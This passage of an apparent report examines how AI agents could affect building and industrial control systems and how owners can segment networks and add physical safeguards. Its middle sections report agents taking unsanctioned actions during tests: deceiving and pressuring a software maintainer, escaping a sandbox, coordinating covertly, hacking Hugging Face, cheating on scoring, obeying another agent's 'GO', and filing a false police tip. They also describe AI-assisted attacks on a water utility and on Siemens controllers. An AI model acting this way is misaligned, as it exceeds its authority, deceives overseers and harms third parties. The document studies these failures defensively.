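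Which side is right depends on the site. A power company with a monitored boundary and a security team on duty at night is considerably harder to attack than Cooling Tower, so the tests probably overstate the danger there. An office tower whose landlord employs no security staff is closer to the laboratory, because neither has active defenders. For such a building, the doubtful assumption is that the agent already has access. The tests show what agents can do from inside the network or next to a controller, but give little idea of how often an agent would get that far. In the intrusion at Monterrey, the attacker used AI to look for a way into a water utility's controls, but there is no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

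Failed attempts also have different consequences in a test and on a real network. If each attempt at Cooling Tower had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, someone who could try five times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the owner, who can then block the next one. Even an unreliable agent may be dangerous to the owner, because a failed attempt may also do damage. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, and the controller in Forescout's laboratory broke while the researchers were trying to do something else with it.

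### No complete building system and no consumer device

None of these tests included a complete BAS, and none began with an agent on an ordinary user's phone or laptop. The WAGO and Danfoss controllers come closest to building equipment, but the researchers examined them as individual products. As a result, no test has measured how an agent would handle a management server, BACnet's priority levels and 120 controllers at once.

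Researchers also told the agents to attack or to help with an attack, so the results apply most directly to misuse, where a malicious person gives the order. A hijacked or overreaching agent might have the same technical ability, but these tests did not address whether it would use that ability on a building's controls. Refusals make this harder to predict. The Next Web reported that in Booz Allen's earlier test, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out.

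A more relevant experiment would put a commercial assistant on a laptop in a mock office, connected to a network with a management server and some BACnet controllers. The researchers would ask the assistant to cool a meeting room by two o'clock and record whether it stopped when the thermostat reached its limit.

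## AI agents in real intrusions and unsanctioned actions

The laboratory tests used equipment that the testers owned or simulated. During 2026, agents also acted against systems whose owners had not consented. The intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was a case of people misusing AI. In the incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, agents working on tests or routine tasks went beyond what they were authorized to do.

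### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into a series of Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts the number of victims at 11 organisations plus a water utility. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material in late February and asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* bases its account on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

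The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, and revised them when they failed, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The attacker told Claude to gather information across the internal network, but showed no prior interest in OT and no real knowledge of it.

During that search Claude found a server that hosted an industrial gateway and software for monitoring and controlling the utility's equipment. Claude identified the gateway, rated it a valuable target and found that its login page required only a password. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

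Dragos writes that Claude identified the gateway "independently", which is true in a limited sense. Claude recognized that the server mattered, but it was carrying out a broad search of a compromised network that the attacker had ordered for a malicious purpose. Such a search is meant to find things like a gateway to the waterworks.

An intruder on the office network could open the gateway's login page and would then need only a password to get in. The usual remedies are to accept connections only from listed workstations and to require a second proof of identity. The tower's management server has the same weakness.

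Some secondary accounts are less precise. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, gives the dates of the wider campaign, December to February, as the dates of the attack on the utility. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, so its evidence does not support blaming a particular group or government.

### What AI added at Monterrey

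Dragos judged that AI had reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but had provided no new way to attack OT. The attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote, combined 49 modules based on publicly known techniques. A second program, for controlling compromised machines, went from basic to polished within two days. Dragos estimates that such work would traditionally take days or weeks, and says Claude recognised the gateway within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network.

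WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security information centre, similarly concluded that AI lets more people target OT but has not yet given them new methods.

The evidence that AI agents reduce the expertise an attacker needs is stronger than the evidence that they save time. An attacker who showed no understanding of industrial systems still reached the right login page. The time saved is an expert's estimate, since nobody carried out the same intrusion by hand for comparison.

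Dragos also concluded that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners need to monitor their OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and at Monterrey the password, a preventive measure, held. The advice is still reasonable, because a long run of wrong passwords on a gateway is easy to notice if somebody is watching.

Dragos based its judgement that AI brought no new OT capability on what it had seen attackers do by May 2026, so the judgement may not hold for later models. By October, models in Booz Allen's laboratory had taken control of a robotic arm.

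### The warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory to owners of a widely used family of industrial controllers. It reports that people are using AI against such controllers directly. The advisory contains three kinds of statement that are easy to confuse.

The agencies observed attackers using AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers searched the internet for poorly protected controllers, got into devices with default or barely configured logins, and read and changed data in the controllers' memory.

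The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing long-term reconnaissance, testing their tools and learning about particular sites so that they could disrupt those sites later.

The advisory warns that unauthorised access could stop industrial processes, interfere with safety systems, injure people and damage equipment. It does not report that any of this had happened, say how many sites were affected or name an attacker.

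Press coverage filled some of these gaps. In the headline *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Smart Industry called the attackers cybercriminals, a term that implies a motive the agencies did not give. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), which dates the advisory to 19 August, described a likely link to suspected Iranian attacks on US water systems, which may be right but is not in the advisory.

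Siemens told Smart Industry that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities, only new techniques against equipment that owners had misconfigured or run insecurely. The agencies also refer to known flaws and tell owners to install the available updates. They say AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time needed to write working attack scripts, but give no measurements. AI wrote the code, but the agencies don't describe an agent choosing its own steps at a controller, so people may have done the rest.

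Commercial Facilities, the US government's category for places such as offices, hotels and shops, is one of the six sectors the agencies list as most targeted. The advisory does not specify what the controllers in those buildings operate. The agencies first recommend making an inventory of the controllers, updating them and taking them off the internet. They also warn that an owner whose contractor has remote access may not realise that a controller is exposed. The tower's landlord would have to ask the controls contractor whether any of its controllers are.

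### AISI's tests in July 2026

The overreach cases started with legitimate tasks. In July, to compare two of its cyber ranges, AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

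In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

Agents also sent malicious files to real people and attempted prompt injection by planting text intended to make other people's AI coding tools run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented it.

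AISI stressed that no agent had escaped from its sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. No technical barrier therefore separated the simulated network from the public internet. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

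The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun adding finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

A faulty task description explains some of the behaviour, because in a number of runs it led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the exercise.

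### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, using sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws they found in an internal service, which supplied software packages to the sandboxes and had its own internet connection.

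OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work separately, but they used the same service to leave messages for one another, share discoveries and divide up work. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

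The difficulty of the test contributed to the intrusion. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. Most had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked their method.

One OpenAI team had seen an agent exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than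 a day before the breach, although a check made after the event may overstate how well the system works.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the warning signs in May and for its own response.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In the tests, which Anthropic's testing partner had built, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

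The false description does not fully explain what Claude did. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. In some of the original incidents, the models tried to stop the task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one remedy, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

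Anthropic disclosed the second set on 9 October. It was milder but closer to everyday use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on paid or protected data, and evading limits on the tool Claude used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

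Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model sent the police an invented report of seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police form marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

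This case is the most relevant to an office or a home. A small model was doing routine work in a browser and was not hacking anything.

### Contact with OT

None of the agents that took unsanctioned actions is reported to have accessed operational technology (OT). The only confirmed access to controllers is described in the Siemens advisory, in which people used AI-written scripts.

| Case | Type | What failed or was missing | Contact with OT |
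|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Misuse | The office network led to a gateway's login page | Attempts to log in failed; no breach found |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Misuse | Controllers were on the internet with weak logins or known flaws | Attackers read and changed controller data; no physical effect reported |
| AISI, July 2026 | Overreach | No limits on internet use and no live monitoring of the test | None reported |
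| OpenAI, July 2026 | Overreach | Isolation from the internet and between agents | None reported |
| Anthropic's security tests | Overreach | A supposedly closed test was connected to the internet | None reported |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | Overreach | Incomplete instructions; restrictions that the model could get around | None reported |

The last four rows are weak evidence that agents would leave building equipment alone. The agents were looking for test answers or completing tasks on web pages, and those goals led them to software companies and websites. Nobody had given them a goal that a controller could help with, such as cooling a room.

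Misuse and overreach also differed in who could intervene. AISI could end its incident within an hour of the alert because the people running the agents wanted them to stop. At Monterrey the person running the agent wanted it to continue, so only the utility or the AI companies could have stopped it. In both cases, agents given a broad or difficult goal found routes that nobody had mentioned, which helped the attacker at Monterrey and surprised the testers at AISI.

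### Why the test rates do not apply to household agents

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) at AISI. This rate is not an estimate of how likely a household agent is to attack a stranger.

AISI had asked the models to break into a simulated network and had removed filters that the public cannot remove. The rate of unsanctioned actions also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The nine runs with unsanctioned actions do not represent nine separate decisions to misbehave, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

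After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during security tasks. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Results from a permissive test can therefore be far too high for a product with its normal safeguards. OpenAI used different models and a different task from AISI, so dividing AISI's 21 per cent by the same factor would not give a reliable household rate.

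Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found the four cases it already knew about, but no others of similar or greater severity. Four in 481 million is not the incident rate for agents with internet access, because the search was broad and the first scan selected only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The transcripts also were not a sample of what people ask agents to do at home.

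Anthropic considers the behaviour in its security tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins, but in the October cases milder overreach also happened on ordinary tasks. Even a very low rate could matter if enough people use agents. At one harmful action per million tasks, ten million tasks a day would produce about ten harmful actions. The actual rate for household agents is unknown, and it is harder to measure than in a laboratory because few users read a full record of what their agent did.

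In the tests at AISI and OpenAI, agents often overstepped their limits when they could not complete the task within them, or believed they could not. An agent in a building could easily face the same kind of problem, for example if someone asks it to cool a meeting room further than the thermostat allows.

### What instructions could and could not do

Instructions influence agents. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from a setup that included ChatGPT's standard instructions, although OpenAI did not separate their effect from that of the surrounding software. Some agents that found the message board at OpenAI refused to join in, reasoning that the activity was clearly hacking.

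But a list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred Haiku from logging in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that the list "did not rule out form submissions". A tenant in the tower could leave a similar gap by telling an agent never to log in to the management server. If the browser is already logged in, the agent can change a set point without breaking the rule.

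Agents can also disregard a limit they have recognised. Before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that its task did not cover real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

A written rule cannot correct a mistake in the setup. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access, although it did. Similarly, a building manager may tell an agent that it is working on a test copy of the server, but this is true only if someone has connected the agent to the copy.

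A boundary outside the model does not depend on the model's judgement, but OpenAI's agents still escaped their sandbox through a service that it had to allow. A sandbox's guarantees must therefore cover every service an agent can use from inside it.

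## Separating building networks and limiting physical harm

The tower's landlord cannot inspect a tenant's laptop or choose a sandbox for the agent running on it, but can segment the building's network to limit which parts the laptop can reach. The landlord can also provide safety cut-outs, manual switches and backups to limit the harm if segmentation fails and a wrong command reaches the boilers.

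### Standards for dividing a network

IEC 62443, the international series of standards on securing industrial control systems, divides a system into zones, which are groups of devices with the same security needs, and conduits, which are controlled connections between zones. Its four security levels describe the threat a zone should withstand, from level 1 (casual or accidental misuse) to level 4 (deliberate attacks by people with large resources and specialist knowledge of control systems). An owner sets a target level for each zone, so the boiler room can have a higher one than the lobby lights.

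This scale fits AI agents badly because it assumes that skill and hostile intent increase together. An overreaching agent may have a skilled attacker's technical ability without any hostile intent.

IFMA's *17 Steps to Securing Your Operational Technology and Supporting IT Infrastructure* gives building owners a checklist that draws on both IEC 62443 and NIST's standards. NIST's 2023 guide remains in force, but on 21 September 2026 NIST released a draft revision and took comments until 30 November. The draft covers building automation in more detail and adds advice on protecting "system management functions", which in the tower would mean the management server.

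NIST published a one-page infographic of immediate steps for owners with little money or staff on 19 August 2026. NIST (2026) describes a multi-year project to work out which controls different types of building need at different security levels. Until the project finishes, a landlord has to judge whether an office tower needs level 1 or level 2.

### Dividing the tower

The work starts with an inventory of every device, what it does, who maintains it and what it connects to. The 120 controllers are probably easy to list because the contractor already has a record of them. A modem that the lift company installed years ago is easier to miss. NIST warns owners to use automated assessment tools with care, because they can disturb the equipment. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), an article from Booz Allen, recommends passive discovery, which means listening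 to existing traffic instead of querying each device. This method misses devices that rarely communicate, so somebody also has to walk through the plant rooms.

The landlord then groups the devices into zones. NIST suggests grouping them by who manages them, how much the owner trusts them, how critical they are, what data they exchange or where they are. In the tower, guest Wi-Fi, the tenant's office network, the management server and the controllers would each become a zone. NIST also suggests a buffer network (often called a DMZ) between zones, where both sides can use a shared service without reaching each other. The page for booking evening cooling belongs in this buffer network instead of on the management server.

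The next job is to list the traffic that the building needs:

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant office network | Booking page in the buffer network | Request evening cooling |
| Management server | Booking page | Collect the requests |
| Management server | Two supervisory controllers | Read values, change set points and schedules |
| Supervisory controllers | Management server | Send alarms |
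| Contractor's entry point in the buffer network | Management server | Maintenance, during approved sessions only |

The server collects the requests, so the booking page never needs to connect to it. A week of recorded traffic would help in drawing up the list, but the engineers have to add the annual boiler test and anything that happens only during a fire, because the recording would miss them.

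The firewall then blocks everything that is not on the list. A rule that stops an alarm from reaching the night guard could do more harm than an intruder, so a cautious landlord would first run the rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, and start blocking during planned maintenance. NIST advises owners to consider how zones will affect daily operations, safety and emergency response.

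Each of the contractor's technicians who connects remotely should have a personal account with two-factor authentication and should reach the server through an intermediate computer that records the session. The building manager should open the connection when there is work to do and close it afterwards. If maintenance takes four hours a month, the connection would be available to an intruder for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of all 8,760 hours. KMC Controls' *How Do You Actually Secure a BACnet Network?*, a manufacturer's guide, advises owners to decide who will keep remote access and who will maintain the network drawings well before the contractor hands over the system.

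Finally, somebody connects an ordinary laptop to each zone and checks that it can reach the permitted services and nothing else. The landlord should repeat this after every change to the switches or the firewall. In a more thorough test, specialists safely imitate an intruder's route from the office network towards the controls. Only 21 per cent of the 330 professionals surveyed for SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) said that their organisations ran such exercises.

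### What each barrier enforces

Suppliers may describe a network as "segmented" when it has any of four quite different barriers.

| Barrier | What it enforces | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network (VLAN) | Which devices share a local network | Whatever the router between virtual networks forwards |
| Firewall | Which addresses may connect to which services | Any command sent over a permitted connection |
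| Protocol-aware filter | Which operations a sender may carry out, such as reading a value but not writing one | A harmful value in a permitted command, unless the filter also limits values |
| One-way gateway | The direction in which data can travel | Outgoing data, including false readings |

Virtual networks are cheap because they use switches the building already has. But they are separated only by settings on that shared equipment, so one wrongly configured port in the tower could put a visitor's phone on the tenant's office network.

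An ordinary firewall can let the management server reach the supervisory controllers and block a laptop. But reading a temperature and changing a set point use the same connection, so the firewall allows both or neither. A protocol-aware filter examines the messages, so it could let a reporting program read every temperature in the tower but block its attempts to write. If the messages are encrypted, as in BACnet/SC, the filter must be placed where they are decrypted.

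A one-way gateway typically has a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no return path. It would physically enforce the push-based arrangement that the December 2025 principles prefer for outside AI services. A firewall that allows only outgoing connections is weaker, since replies come back over each connection and may contain instructions. However, the contractor cannot correct a fault from its own office through a one-way gateway.

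### Counting the controllers a device can reach

An exposure count is a simple way to compare designs. For each starting point, it counts the controllers that a sender there could reach with a command without breaking into another machine.

If the landlord had put everything in the tower on one flat network, a guest's phone could send messages directly to the two supervisory controllers, which would pass them to the 118 field controllers below. The zones described above keep the phone from reaching any of these 120 controllers. The management server can still reach all of them because it manages them, so an intruder or agent in control of the server could too.

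The landlord can lower that number by dividing the server's authority. The simplest way is to run two servers, one for each supervisory controller, and set the firewall to block each server from the other's half. Each server can then reach only 60 controllers, 1 supervisory and 59 field.

| Starting point | Flat network | Zones, one server | Zones, two servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's phone | 120 | 0 | 0 |
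| Tenant's laptop | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Contractor during an approved session on one server | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| A management server under an intruder's control | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Operator's workstation logged in to every server | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The operator's workstation can undo the division. Staff will want one screen for the whole building, and if that workstation can send commands to both halves, an attacker who takes it over would have as much control as if they had taken over the original server. An overview screen that receives data from both servers but cannot write to either would avoid this.

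Dividing the network to get the lower number would give the operators more work. They would have to change the schedule twice during a heatwave, manage two sets of accounts, and update and back up two servers. The firewall would also have to block commands between the two supervisory controllers. But air handlers in one half may need the reading from an outdoor thermometer in the other, so the landlord would have to maintain a rule that lets it through.

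The landlord could instead divide control by function. Suppose that 100 field controllers run air boxes, 12 run the central plant (air handlers, pumps, chillers and boilers) and 6 run doors. Each group could have its own server, with only the contractor able to change the two supervisory controllers' own settings. A firewall could not enforce this division because each supervisory controller serves a mixture of equipment. The landlord would need a protocol-aware filter or permissions in the devices themselves. Separate server software alone would leave each server able to command all 120 controllers, because they would accept commands from any of the three servers.

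The largest count would then be 100, but that could be less dangerous than a count of 60. An intruder who controls 100 air boxes can make people uncomfortable, while one who controls 60 mixed controllers may be able to operate a boiler and the lobby doors. The exposure count measures only how many controllers an intruder can reach, so the landlord still has to weigh what each one can do. The count of zero for the tenant's laptop also leaves out the booking page, which an agent could still use through the office manager's login.

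### Where separation breaks down

Organisations often have less separation than their drawings show. Capra and colleagues say that some rely on air gaps (the complete absence of a network connection) that no longer exist. Undocumented connections, temporary devices and removable media can all bridge them. Network rules do not cover devices that people carry in by hand. At one global manufacturer, Booz Allen traced 60 per cent of the incidents of unknown origin to USB devices carried by insiders. That figure comes from one company, and the article does not give the number of incidents.

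Forgotten remote connections are a similar problem. In Christopher's survey, 31 per cent of respondents had no formal central inventory of the remote access points into their control systems, or no inventory at all. Of the 330 respondents, 22 per cent reported an incident, and half of those (roughly 36) said it involved unauthorised access from outside, a category wider than supplier access. Stronger checks on remote sessions were rare. No more than 13 per cent had fully introduced session recording, live approval of each session or controls that recognise industrial protocols. The most common obstacles were a lack of internal resources (60 per cent) and old equipment that could not support the controls (46 per cent).

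Shared logins give intruders another way past a firewall. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that respondents to the 2026 edition of the survey named the compromise of logins shared between IT and OT as often as ransomware, at 31 per cent each. If an operator's office password also opens the management server, an intruder who steals it can use a connection that the firewall permits. The remedy is to give OT its own accounts, which do not depend on the office's login system.

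Capra and colleagues also mention a US natural gas compression facility where intruders entered the IT network through a targeted email, moved into the OT network and put ransomware on both. In a 2020 alert, CISA blamed a lack of robust segmentation. The intruders never gained control of the process, but the operator shut the facility down for about two days because staff could no longer monitor parts of the process.

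Rule changes are harder to measure, because a firewall rule a technician added for one afternoon looks like any other rule a year later. A configuration mistake also broke the isolation of Anthropic's security tests. Giving every temporary rule an expiry date is an easy precaution.

None of this gives a reliable figure for how many office buildings have working segmentation. In Christopher's survey, 32 per cent of respondents had introduced or expanded it during the previous year, but some of the others may already have had it, and most respondents work in industry.

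Some owners have good reasons not to separate their networks fully. Some old systems cannot "even be isolated from the rest of the network" without serious operational problems, according to John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, whom The IT Nerd quoted in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Capra and colleagues report an April 2026 survey of more than 100 US federal IT and security leaders. In it, 56 per cent named old systems as one of the two biggest barriers to stricter access controls in OT, and 44 per cent named governance split between IT, OT and outside operators.

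Strand's objection is strongest for a power station or a hospital, where an hour's interruption can endanger people. An office tower can usually schedule the work for a weekend. Its problem is closer to the divided responsibility that the federal leaders describe, since the landlord, the tenant and the contractor would all have to agree on the list of permitted traffic.

### Prevention and detection

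These failures support Dragos' argument after Monterrey that owners need to detect intruders as well as block them. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* argues that the best-prepared organisations extend monitoring down to supervisory systems, controllers and remote sites, "where adversaries increasingly aim to operate". Christopher found that 49 per cent of respondents had detection designed for OT, but only 20 per cent had full visibility of site-wide operations (Level 3 of the Purdue model) and 10 per cent had it for local supervisory systems (Level 2).

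In a comment published with that survey, Dragos co-founder Robert M. Lee wrote that "when we look more we start to find more". The 2026 survey gives this some support, since dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38 per cent of reported incidents, more than any other method (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

Lee's remark also complicates the survey's main finding, that the share of organisations with an incident rose from 22 to 34 per cent in a year. Better detection could account for part of the rise, as could a change in who answered, since the number of respondents more than doubled to 696.

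Prevention is valuable because it does not depend on anyone noticing an intrusion. Only 41 per cent of the incidents in the 2026 survey were detected within 24 hours, down from more than half in the two previous years. Even detection within 24 hours would come far too late to stop an intrusion like the one in Booz Allen's mock factory, which took 16 minutes.

Automatic isolation could in principle contain a fast intruder before people can respond, but software that disconnects a suspicious controller might also disconnect smoke control during a fire. Industrial Defender's *how to maintain cyber secure building infrastructure*, a vendor's guide, calls automatic isolation a "tempting solution" for buildings but warns that facilities experts must be involved because building systems perform life-safety functions.

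It is safer to decide in advance which connections the building can lose. In the tower, an automatic response could close the contractor's connection and the link to the booking page, because the controllers would keep running on their last settings. Capra and colleagues report that planning for isolation is also one of eight principles for connecting OT that CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published in January 2026.

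Dragos's argument is strongest for a utility or a hospital with staff who can investigate an alert at any hour. The tower has no such staff, and its landlord would benefit more from closing unnecessary connections first. Simple detection would still be worthwhile, such as a message to the building manager's phone whenever somebody logs in to the server at night or repeatedly enters a wrong password.

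### Safeguards that do not depend on the network

An intruder who controls the management server can send any command the server can. Preventing a boiler from overheating then depends on equipment that takes no commands from the server.

The simplest example of a safeguard that works independently of the controller is a high-limit thermostat on the boiler. The installer wires it into the burner's own circuit, where it cuts power to the burner if the water gets too hot. Even if the controller keeps signaling for heat, the burner stays off until somebody resets the thermostat by hand. Similar devices stop a fan before its pressure damages a duct, or close an outdoor air damper before a coil freezes. On a refrigeration unit, a separate cut-out in the defrost heater's circuit would work whatever temperature the controller was set to.

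A maximum set point stored in the controller gives weaker protection, because someone with access to the controller may be able to change the maximum too. Some industrial controllers have a physical key switch, and NIST advises leaving the key in the "Run" position except during programming. This makes it harder to replace the controller's program remotely, though an attacker may still be able to change set points.

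Hardwired limits respond to one extreme reading, so they can miss a harmful combination of readings, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. An office at 29 °C is unpleasant but would not trip a limit. A cut-out can only stop the equipment, which is right for a boiler but may be wrong for the cooling in a server room.

Fire and life-safety systems need more complete separation. In a sound design, the fire alarm panel has its own wiring and battery and uses relays to stop fans and unlock exits. The BAS can read the panel's status but cannot command it. If the panel cuts power to the locks on an escape route, the doors unlock even if the access control server is sending a command to keep them locked. BACnet's priority levels cannot provide the same assurance, because the sender of a command chooses its priority.

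The landlord can check this separation without knowing about hacking, by holding a planned fire drill with the management server disconnected. The fans should still stop and the exits should still open.

### Running the building by hand

Manual control lets staff keep essential equipment running while they disconnect the computers. Many fans and pumps have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto" on the motor's panel. In the "hand" position, the motor runs regardless of what the controller commands. The switch may bypass some safety devices if the installer wired it badly, so an engineer should check the wiring before an emergency.

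In the tower, nobody could adjust 100 air boxes above the ceilings by hand. But the central plant has only 12 controllers, and a competent technician could probably keep the main fans and pumps running by hand, with uneven temperatures on the office floors. Covering 48 hours would take six eight-hour shifts, so a landlord with one technician would need help from the contractor, whose other customers might be asking for the same help.

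Industrial operators are often unsure whether they could keep running safely in manual mode. Zorz reports that only 15 per cent of the 696 practitioners in the 2026 SANS survey said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent, the largest group, did not know. The other 85 per cent would therefore not necessarily have to shut down, and those who do not know could find out by running a test.

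Security leaders were far more confident. Every leader who answered a separate set of questions expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of IT. Thirty-eight per cent expected to run indefinitely with OT cut off from other networks, and 62 per cent expected to manage temporarily with manual controls. The leaders were asked about a less serious failure, since losing the office network is not as bad as losing central control of the plant, and SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller. But the leaders had done little to check their expectations. Only 14 per cent reported routine technical testing, and 58 per cent of their tabletop exercises required the plant managers, engineers and operators who would have to run things by hand.

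The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, cited the 15 per cent figure in arguing that the ability to keep operating should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The coalition's founders include the security vendors Claroty and Forescout, which stand to gain from more spending on OT security, although manual operation is one of the few remedies they do not sell.

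The survey covers industrial production, so the figure is weak evidence about offices. Unlike a waterworks operator, a landlord can often send people home.

### Tested recovery

A backup is useful only if staff can restore it to the equipment. In Christopher's 2025 survey, 66 per cent of respondents included backup or failover procedures for OT in their recovery planning, but only a third tested or simulated recovery. Nineteen per cent of the reported incidents took more than a month to fix.

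Testing appears to help. In the 2026 survey, 46 per cent of organisations that fully included OT in their plans and tested them at least once a year said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and those that test may also have more money and staff. A draft guide from NIST (2026), written with equipment makers including Siemens and Rockwell Automation, covers response and recovery in industrial control systems.

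Recovery also depends on particular people and suppliers. Zorz reports that 68 per cent of respondents said losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk, and 58 per cent said they would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared. The tower is at least as dependent, because the contractor may hold the only copies of the controllers' programs. The landlord should have a right to those copies under the contract and keep a set offline, along with the wiring diagrams and a printed list of normal set points.

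A rehearsal on one spare controller would show whether the copies work and how long each takes to load. If each took 20 minutes, one technician would need 40 hours to restore all 120 controllers, but only four hours for the 12 that run the central plant.

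## What a sandbox for agents must guarantee

The landlord runs the firewall that protects the tower, but the tenant or the employee whose laptop runs the agent would have to set up a sandbox, because it restricts the agent itself. Current sandboxes mainly protect a user's own files and code, but one that protects a building's equipment must meet a stricter requirement.

### The requirement

The sandbox must prevent an agent, its child processes (the programs it starts) and any agents it directs from reaching any OT device except through a gateway that accepts only listed commands within set limits.

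An agent can reach a device if it can send the device a command through any combination of network connections, logins and tools, in any number of steps. Suppose a firewall stops an agent from connecting to the management server, but the agent can direct a second agent on a computer that the firewall allows to connect. The first agent can then reach the server and the 120 controllers that the server commands. An engineer can check a design by drawing each machine, account and tool as a point, with an arrow for everything that one can do to another. If the engineer then removes the gateway from the drawing, no path of arrows should lead from the agent to the server or a controller.

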